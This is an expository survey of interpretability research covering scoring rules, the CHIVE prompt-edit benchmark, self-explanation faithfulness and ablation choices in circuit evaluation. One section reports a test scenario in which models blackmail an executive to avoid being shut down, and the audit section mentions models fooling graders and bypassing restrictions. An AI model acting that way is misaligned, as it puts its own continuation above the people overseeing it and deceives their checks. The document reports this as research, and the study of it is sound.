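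Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report gets a worse expected score. They treat higher scores as better, but most of the recent literature treats lower scores as better, as *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes.

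Some reasonable-looking scoring rules are not proper, such as the absolute difference between q and y. If a behaviour has a probability of 0.3, an honest prediction of 0.3 has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. A prediction of zero has an expected error of only 0.3, so the rule rewards forecasters for predicting that the behaviour never happens.

The Brier score avoids this. If the true probability is p, the expected score is

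p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only if q = p. For the log score with any number of outcomes,

Σ p_i log(1/q_i) = Σ p_i log(1/p_i) + Σ p_i log(p_i/q_i).

The first sum on the right is the entropy of the model's distribution, which measures how unpredictable its replies are. The second is the KL divergence, KL(p‖q). Using q instead of p therefore adds exactly KL(p‖q) to the expected loss. Honesty is best because this divergence is zero only when q = p.

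A tester can therefore compare two explanations by KL divergence without knowing the model's probabilities. The tester samples replies from the model, computes each explanation's average log score on those replies, and subtracts one average from the other. The entropy cancels, so the result estimates the difference between the two divergences.

The Brier and log scores differ greatly in how much they penalize errors about rare behaviour. After the instruction is deleted, the training explanation predicts harmful answers in 0.1% of replies, while the true rate is 5%. This error adds 0.0024 to its expected Brier score, the same penalty as for predicting 54.9% when the true rate is 50%. Under the log score, the penalty for the error about harmful answers is about 30 times as large as for the error near 50%. The log score is the better choice for rare behaviour, although it becomes infinite if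 a behaviour that was given zero probability occurs.

### Predicting the effect of prompt edits

Counterfactual simulatability applies this idea to explanations in words, judging an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs. Testing this on realistic behaviour takes a large collection of changed prompts with known results. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that produces such a collection automatically.

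CHIVE works in four steps:

1. It samples 30 responses from the model under study to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a response.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways and samples 30 new responses each time. Another model answers the fixed question for every response, which gives the behaviour's frequency before and after each edit.
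4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the investigator's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to describe a piece of code with a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function adds `min` to a random number below `max`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns values from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the parameters `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 responses contained the error. With the names `upper` and `lower`, the error still appeared 57% of the time. Gemma apparently relied on what the names suggest instead of the arithmetic.

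From these experiments, Karvonen and colleagues wrote claims that a specific edit changes a behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. This margin is sensible because the measurements are noisy. With 30 responses, a frequency of 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and the difference between two such frequencies has a standard error of about 13. They also removed claims whose edits changed several things at once, whose results could not be reproduced, or whose mechanism was too vague. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

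They then tested whether interpretability tools help predict which claims are true. An AI model read the original transcript and a claim, and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times to read the activity inside the model under study.

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.
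- A **natural-language autoencoder** describes the activity at a chosen token in words.
- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks the activity down into a small number of features, each with a short description.

The table gives the results for Gemma with three predictors. The score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

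| Available to the predictor | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. With Opus, allowing 2 to 10 tool calls or showing more tokens per call changed the score by −0.012 to +0.004 relative to reading the transcript alone.

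The tools influenced the predictions, sometimes for the better. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a fragment of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The natural-language autoencoder showed this idea at every token and showed nothing about decompilers. Opus correctly concluded that Gemma had memorised the explanation and would repeat it even if the surrounding code were removed.

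In another case, Gemma looked up a Twitch channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, which led Opus to predict that changing the default would make no difference. When Opus had only the transcript, it identified that the name appeared nowhere else in it.

Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the tools describe the suspected cause and the behaviour but not the relationship between them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. The natural-language autoencoder also made Opus more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones.

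AUROC is also not a proper scoring rule. It depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a predictor could halve all of them and get the same score. The experiment therefore shows that the tools did not help predictors rank the claims, but it leaves open whether the tools made the probabilities more accurate.

### What the result means for audits

Anthropic, where three of the paper's four authors work, uses tools like these to audit its models before release. In an August 2026 post accompanying the paper, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why the result may not carry over to audits. Most of the behaviours that CHIVE finds are simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story. Auditors study more sophisticated behaviours, such as writing code to fool a grader, which the model may represent more clearly. Auditors can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output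 is unusually specific. And they often want to find out what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something, rather than predict the effect of changing a prompt.

They don't find this entirely reassuring. If a tool suggests that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a restriction, this is good news only if the model would not have bypassed the restriction without that belief, which is a counterfactual claim. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive until an experiment tests them. They also observe that most audits don't report what a reader could have concluded from the transcript alone.

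The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit. That habit often shows up as a concept absent from the prompt, such as a secret word, so an auditor can look for anything out of place. In CHIVE, however, the cause is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

We also can't infer much about circuits from this result, because nobody has yet tested whether a circuit would help a predictor in CHIVE. Karvonen and colleagues did not allow interventions on the prompt or on internal activity, since these would come close to running the experiment that the predictor had to predict. They suggest that activity alone may not contain enough information about causes, and that tools may need access to the model's weights or circuits.

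The small number of responses is a serious limitation for studying rare behaviour. If a behaviour occurs in none of 30 responses, its true rate could still be about 9.5%, since a behaviour with that rate would be absent from about 5% of such samples ((1 − 0.095)^30 ≈ 0.05). The investigator also ignores any behaviour that occurs in less than 30% of the original responses. In the running example, deleting the instruction raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.1% to 5%. CHIVE would not investigate the harmful answer, and if it did, it would classify the change of 4.9 percentage points as no effect. Even after the edit, about 21% of samples of 30 responses would contain no harmful answer.

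In 150 responses, one would expect seven or eight harmful answers after the edit and usually none before it, so detecting this change would not take an impractical number of responses. Karvonen and colleagues say they would like to include rarer behaviours, which would require more responses per edit.

### Explanations that models give of themselves

A model can also explain its own behaviour in words, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about such explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues gave short descriptions to 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and collected a yes-or-no judgement and an explanation for each. One task was to decide whether a patient has heart disease, and others concerned income, employees who might leave and moral dilemmas.

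Five other models then predicted the original model's answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. For most tasks, the similar case was another real record that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol. Using real records avoids the implausible combinations that artificial edits can produce. The test used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets.

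Mayne and colleagues measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For instance, an increase from 70% to 80% is a normalised gain of 33%. The explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The average normalised gain was 6% for moral dilemmas and 43% for predicting diabetes.

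Most of this gain doesn't depend on a model's knowledge of itself. When Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, 88% to 95% of the gain remained. They interpret the rest as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues looked for such access by training each of two models to predict the effects of prompt edits on itself and on the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did.

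Some explanations were misleading. In about 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, a car would hit four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, with the explanation that it should not intervene when the numbers are equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. They caution that their measure is an average and may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

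The measure also treats each answer as fixed, although some models' answers to the same question vary between runs. Mayne and colleagues measured a normalised gain of 36% for Qwen3-32B, but calculated that even a predictor who always knew the most likely answer would reach only 78%. Asking predictors for probabilities and using the log score would avoid this problem, because a prediction of 60% can be exactly right for a model that says yes 60% of the time.

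Karvonen and colleagues tested self-explanations on the claims from CHIVE and got a different result from Mayne and colleagues. Explanations from the original models did not help any of five predictors. After training on the investigators' explanations, the models gave confident, specific explanations that were often wrong. These helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Mayne and colleagues studied judgements about structured records, while CHIVE contains mistakes and unusual behaviour in response to open-ended prompts.

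The strength of the predictors may be another reason. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) changed yes-or-no general-knowledge questions in seven ways, such as replacing "all" with "some". Explanations raised a weaker AI judge's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger one's by about 0.15. The stronger judge already did better without explanations, so it had less to gain. The judges could decline to predict for lack of information, so part of these gains may come from their guessing more often when given explanations.

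The 28 people in the study always had to guess, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 3.2 to 4.4. A proper scoring rule applied to stated probabilities would penalise this overconfidence, which accuracy does not measure. The gain in accuracy also depended on how Hong and Roth had changed the questions. It was largest, at 6 percentage points, when they added relevant facts, and close to zero when an AI model had written the new questions.

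### Many reasoning traces for one prompt

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace of this reasoning is not enough to show what caused the answer. The model samples its reasoning token by token, so a prompt leads to a distribution of traces. A sentence that appears just before a decision may have influenced it, or the model might have made the same decision without that sentence.

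The test used a fictional scenario in which a model manages a company's email. The model learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning may include sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader of one trace might conclude that the model acted to preserve itself.

Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For every sentence in a trace, they sampled 100 new continuations from the text before it. They sorted the resulting actions into six types, ranging from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown. They defined a sentence's importance as the KL divergence between the distribution of actions without it and the distribution with it.

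Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few sentences later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling whenever the idea returned, and compared only traces in which it never appeared. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared for good after one to four rounds, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the model formed a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, were more important.

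A KL divergence of 0.003 means the probability of blackmail changed by at most about 4 percentage points. The statements about survival therefore seem to have done little to cause the blackmail, even though they look like its motive. The same divergence would still allow an action with a probability of 0.1% to become about four times as likely, so the result is weaker evidence about rare actions.

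Macar and colleagues' method changes only the written reasoning, and a model's internal activity might reflect a motive that never appears in the text. They therefore do not claim that the models have no drive for self-preservation. They also studied few scenarios, and sampling 100 continuations for every sentence takes a lot of computation.

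## How the choice of ablation changes the verdict

Running a circuit on its own requires ablating the rest of the model, so its faithfulness score compares the full model with a circuit whose surrounding signals have been replaced. A bad score may mean that the circuit lacks an important part, or that the replacement disrupted parts that work well in the full model. A circuit that scores well may be right, or may only happen to work with that particular replacement.

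Suppose a component in a circuit adds x to a signal from outside the circuit and then subtracts 5, and the outside signal is 5 on every prompt. In the full model, the component outputs x. Mean and resample ablation both replace the signal with 5, so the component still outputs x. Zero ablation replaces it with 0, so the component outputs x − 5, even though the circuit is unchanged.

### How far one circuit's score can move

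*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they ablate a model. They choose how finely to divide the model, whether to replace a component's whole output or only single connections, what to use as the replacement, and which token positions to change. They also choose whether to remove the original signals or restore them in a run on an altered prompt, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on the rest of the model. The seven earlier studies that the paper reviewed each used a different combination.

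Wang and colleagues reported that their John-and-Mary circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They replaced the output of whole attention heads with averages, at every token position where the circuit did not include that head. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other ablations. Replacing single connections instead of whole heads raised the score to a median well over 100%, even though this is the closest test of the published circuit, which specifies connections. Using activity from one other prompt instead of an average lowered the score, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Ablating at all token positions also lowered it. Averaging over more prompts raised it, probably because an average over a few prompts still favours particular names.

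The order of averaging also mattered. Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's average logit difference by the model's. When Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, the result was much higher. For example, if the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, dividing the averages gives 98%, but averaging the percentages (75% and 1,000%) gives 538%. Prompts on which the model's logit difference is near zero can dominate the second calculation, and some prompts in the experiment had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

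Miller and colleagues recommend ablating connections if the circuit specifies connections, and distinguishing between token positions if it specifies positions. They think the other choices about how to ablate often have no single correct answer.

### What the replacement leaves running

One example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its workings are fully known. At each position it outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its attention heads needs each character's position, which it gets directly from the input. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resample ablation of that connection changes nothing and the connection can stay out of the circuit. Zero ablation destroys the position information, so the connection has to be in the circuit.

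Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery methods on this model and a similar one. Their reference circuits contained the connections needed under zero ablation, but the methods used resample ablation, and none fully recovered the references. Miller and colleagues changed the references to the connections needed under resample ablation and adapted all three methods to work on connections. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly.

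In the John-and-Mary task, replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages over prompts with other names preserves the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit must supply it as well. Averaging over ordinary web text would also remove it, so a description of mean ablation is incomplete unless it specifies which prompts were averaged.

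Resample ablation can hide a circuit's omission of the components behind a rare output. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer with probability 0.001 on every test prompt, and the components responsible are equally active on all of them. A circuit can leave those components out and still reproduce the 0.001, because resample ablation supplies the same activity from another prompt. A perfect match on the harmful answer's log ratio would then be no evidence that the circuit explains the answer. A better test would take the replacement activity from prompts on which the model never gives the harmful answer. The problem is smaller for a component that is active only after a trigger phrase. Activity from an ordinary prompt removes that component's effect, so the omission is detectable as long as the test includes the trigger.

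### Scores that rank the worse circuit higher

An ablation that lowered every circuit's score by the same amount would not change how the circuits rank. The October 2026 study by Geng and colleagues compared metrics on pairs of equally large circuits and also varied the ablation. They measured each circuit's KL divergence from the model on 100 prompts, with resample, mean or zero ablation, and then its behaviour on 100 other prompts, always with resample ablation. Behaviour means the share of answers that match the model's top answer or, for the greater-than task, the share of predicted years that are valid. A pair is misranked if the circuit with the worse behaviour has the lower KL divergence.

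The study covers four tasks in ordinary language models: the John-and-Mary, greater-than and docstring tasks, and completing three-letter acronyms. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues edited the published circuits, replacing from one part to 75% of the parts with others. This involved no discovery method, so any misranking came from the evaluation. In another, they ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task and compared circuits found by the same method. With KL divergence and resample ablation, between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs were misranked, depending on the method.

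The table combines the four tasks. The loss is the difference in behaviour between the two circuits of a misranked pair, in percentage points.

| Circuits | Ablation used for KL | Pairs misranked | Median loss | Pairs misranked with a loss of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Resample | 5.7% | 1.0 | 0.7% |
| Edited | Mean | 15.5% | 3.0 | 5.9% |
| Edited | Zero | 32.1% | 14.1 | 21.0% |
| Discovered | Resample | 18.0% | 0.7 | 0.7% |
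| Discovered | Mean | 27.6% | 1.0 | 2.6% |
| Discovered | Zero | 41.2% | 1.7 | 9.5% |

The largest change was for edited greater-than circuits, where the share of misranked pairs rose from 4.4% with resample ablation and 6.2% with mean ablation to 53.4% with zero ablation, which is worse than chance. Mean and resample ablation both preserve information that all the prompts share, such as the fact that a two-digit ending is due. Zero ablation removes this information, which may well be why it led to more misranked pairs.

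Zero ablation sometimes gives more accurate rankings than mean ablation. In comparisons between the published John-and-Mary circuit and edited versions of it, KL divergence misranked 33.9% of pairs with mean ablation and 3.9% with zero ablation.

Geng and colleagues also used ten small models built around known circuits. In one, the known circuit matched 99.9% of the model's answers. With zero ablation, KL divergence still misranked 71.7% of comparisons between this circuit and edited versions, with an average loss of 61 points.

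For discovered circuits in the four language-model tasks, replacing KL divergence with the logit difference or the probability difference changed the misranking rate by less than 4 percentage points under any ablation. Switching from resample to zero ablation raised the rate by more than 20 points under every metric. In 8.5% of comparisons across the three ablations, the worse circuit scored better on all three metrics, so agreement between metrics does not guarantee a correct ranking.

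For edited circuits, the best metric depended on both the task and the ablation. With zero ablation, KL divergence misranked 19.5% of the pairs on the John-and-Mary task and 53.4% on the greater-than task, while the logit difference misranked 78.7% and 24.6%. Geng and colleagues scored a circuit higher for a larger logit difference rather than for one closer to the model's, so some of the logit difference's errors may come from rewarding circuits that exceeded the model's value.

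### Errors of KL divergence or a difference in criteria

Some of these misrankings do not reflect a flaw in KL divergence. When both measurements use resample ablation, they differ only in the prompts and the criterion, and top-answer agreement has known weaknesses as a criterion.

In the earlier near tie between answers at 45.1% and 44.9%, a circuit that swaps the two probabilities gets the top answer wrong, but its KL divergence is only about 0.00001 nats. Suppose that on another prompt the model's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and a second circuit gives 0.55 and 0.45. It gets the top answer right, but its divergence is 0.29 nats. If the circuits are otherwise equal, the first ranks higher by KL divergence and the second by top-answer agreement. The first is the better choice for someone who wants to explain the output distribution. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two criteria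 can disagree, and ask whether the resulting losses are large.

With resample ablation, most of the misranked pairs differ too little to matter. Each circuit answered 100 test prompts with three different replacement prompts, so in tasks with a single answer the smallest possible difference is one answer in 300, or 0.33 points. The median loss for discovered circuits is two answers in 300, which is far too few to rule out chance. Many of the circuits were also nearly perfect. On greater-than, those found by EAP-IG averaged 99.7%, which leaves little room for one to be better than another. Only 36 of the 959 misranked pairs had a loss of 5 points or more. Those 36 deserve attention, but the headline range of 13.2% to 24.4% is weak evidence about whether KL divergence picks bad circuits.

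The two criteria probably agree more often when circuits differ a lot in quality. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) found in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that KL divergence and the share of mismatched top answers were highly correlated in all their experiments.

The evidence about ablation is much stronger. Geng and colleagues kept the circuits, the metric and the behavioural measurements fixed, and changed only the ablation used for the score. The share of edited pairs misranked with a loss of at least 5 points rose from 0.7% to 21.0%, which a difference in criteria can't explain.

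The experiment shows that one circuit can be better than another under one ablation and much worse under a different one. It doesn't show that resample ablation is the right choice, because the behavioural test always uses resample ablation, which gives scores based on it an advantage. If the test had used zero ablation, scores based on zero ablation would probably have looked better.

### Restoring the original signals

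Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings partly to "context distortion", meaning that the parts inside a circuit receive different inputs than they do in the full model, and that some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test this, they chose 100 pairs of discovered or published circuits that were misranked on both sets of prompts, each with a loss of at least 0.5 points. They then restored some of the replaced signals to their full-model values on the same prompt, without changing the circuits.

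For each pair, they tried up to 50 sets of signals, ten at each of five sizes. In 96 of the 100 cases, at least one set reversed the ranking on both the original prompts and new ones. In 60 cases, a set of the smallest size was enough, typically one that restored the inputs to a single component.

The figure of 96 is weaker evidence than it looks because the search had many chances to succeed. If a randomly chosen set had a 10% chance of reversing a ranking, 50 independent tries would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success. Checking the result on new prompts rules out a reversal that depends on the original prompts, but a lucky choice of signals would also pass. The experiment had no matched random controls. One useful control would be to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how many it reverses.

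The result is good evidence that rankings are sensitive to the signals around a circuit, but weaker evidence that the original signals favour the better circuit. Restoring those signals also can't serve as a new score because, as Geng and colleagues point out, they may contain information that the circuit could not compute. If all the original signals were restored, every circuit would match the model exactly.

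### Statistical tests of a circuit

Shi and colleagues propose three strict tests of whether a single circuit has the properties its discoverers would want, rather than ranking circuits.

- **Equivalence:** on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the reverse.
- **Independence:** when the rest of the model runs without the circuit, its performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
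- **Minimality:** every connection should matter. To find out what an irrelevant connection looks like, Shi and colleagues add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the added connections. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that.

Two circuits in compiled models passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated text passed independence and minimality, and the docstring circuit passed only minimality. The John-and-Mary and greater-than circuits failed all three.

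The equivalence test ignores the size of errors. The earlier circuit, whose logit difference alternates between 6 and 0 while the model's is always 3, passes because it outperforms the model half the time. A circuit whose logit difference is always 2.999 would fail, given enough prompts, even though it almost matches the model. Passing also means only that the test found no significant evidence against the circuit, which is more likely with few prompts. The circuit still needs replacement signals, so each result applies only to the ablation used.

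### Different circuits that work equally well

A circuit's score can also be precise even when the search that found the circuit is unstable. Using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Méloux and colleagues resampled each dataset 100 times, drawing prompts with replacement, and repeated the search each time. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either circuit, was 0.56. It was about 0.8 when they used newly generated datasets or paraphrased prompts.

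Part of the instability comes from the model. Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on every prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With a common fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The search settings sometimes mattered even more. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 connections and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only three connections (an overlap of 0.086), yet they mismatched the model's top answer almost equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts.

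*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found the same pattern in a more controlled setting. The task was to copy a token from earlier in a random sequence, and the researchers searched for circuits separately with rare and common tokens in five Pythia models. Connections found for only one frequency group helped with all of them. Adding such connections to a shared core raised accuracy by 0.76 on their own group and by 0.73 on the others. The overlap between circuits alone would suggest slight specialisation, since in the largest model it averaged 0.39 within a group and 0.37 between groups.

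Under resample ablation, this small advantage on a circuit's own group was statistically significant in every model. It almost vanished under zero ablation and was not significant under mean ablation. The researchers conclude that resampling probably produced it, but this may be premature. Zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near chance, which left little room for any advantage. In those models, the advantage was larger under mean ablation (0.05 to 0.07) than under resample ablation (0.02 to 0.03), but the mean-ablation measurements were too noisy to distinguish it from zero.

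The unit of ablation had a much bigger effect. Some researchers keep all the outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. This raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.22 in the smallest model and 0.85 in the largest, so a very incomplete circuit could look nearly faithful. But in the John-and-Mary task, Miller and colleagues got higher scores by ablating single connections. The coarser test can therefore raise or lower scores, so readers can't apply one correction to its results.

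### What a score has to state

The statement that a circuit "recovers 87%" is nearly impossible to interpret without knowing how the figure was measured. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over prompts with three unrelated names, except at the token positions where their circuit includes that head. GPT-2 small's average logit difference on prompts from 15 templates then fell to 87% of its normal value. Changing the prompts, the metric, the ablation or the order of averaging could change that number.

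The verdict on a circuit still lacks a measure of uncertainty, both in the circuit's score and in which connections the search selects. Resampling the test prompts shows how much a fixed circuit's score could vary by chance. When comparing two circuits, researchers should run both on the same resampled prompts, because much of the variation affects them equally and cancels. To claim that particular connections carry out the behaviour, they also have to repeat the search on resampled data. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the circuits found over 100 or more resamples overlap by at least 0.8 on average. Their own average was 0.56.

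Testing a finished circuit under a second or third ablation takes little work compared with finding the circuit. If the ranking of two circuits reverses between ablations, researchers can report which is better under each one, but they have no basis for calling either circuit better in general.

To support a claim about harmful replies, researchers also need to measure how often the full model gives such replies on the replacement prompts. If it gives them as often as on the test prompts, the signals from outside the circuit may be producing the harmful replies that the circuit seems to explain.
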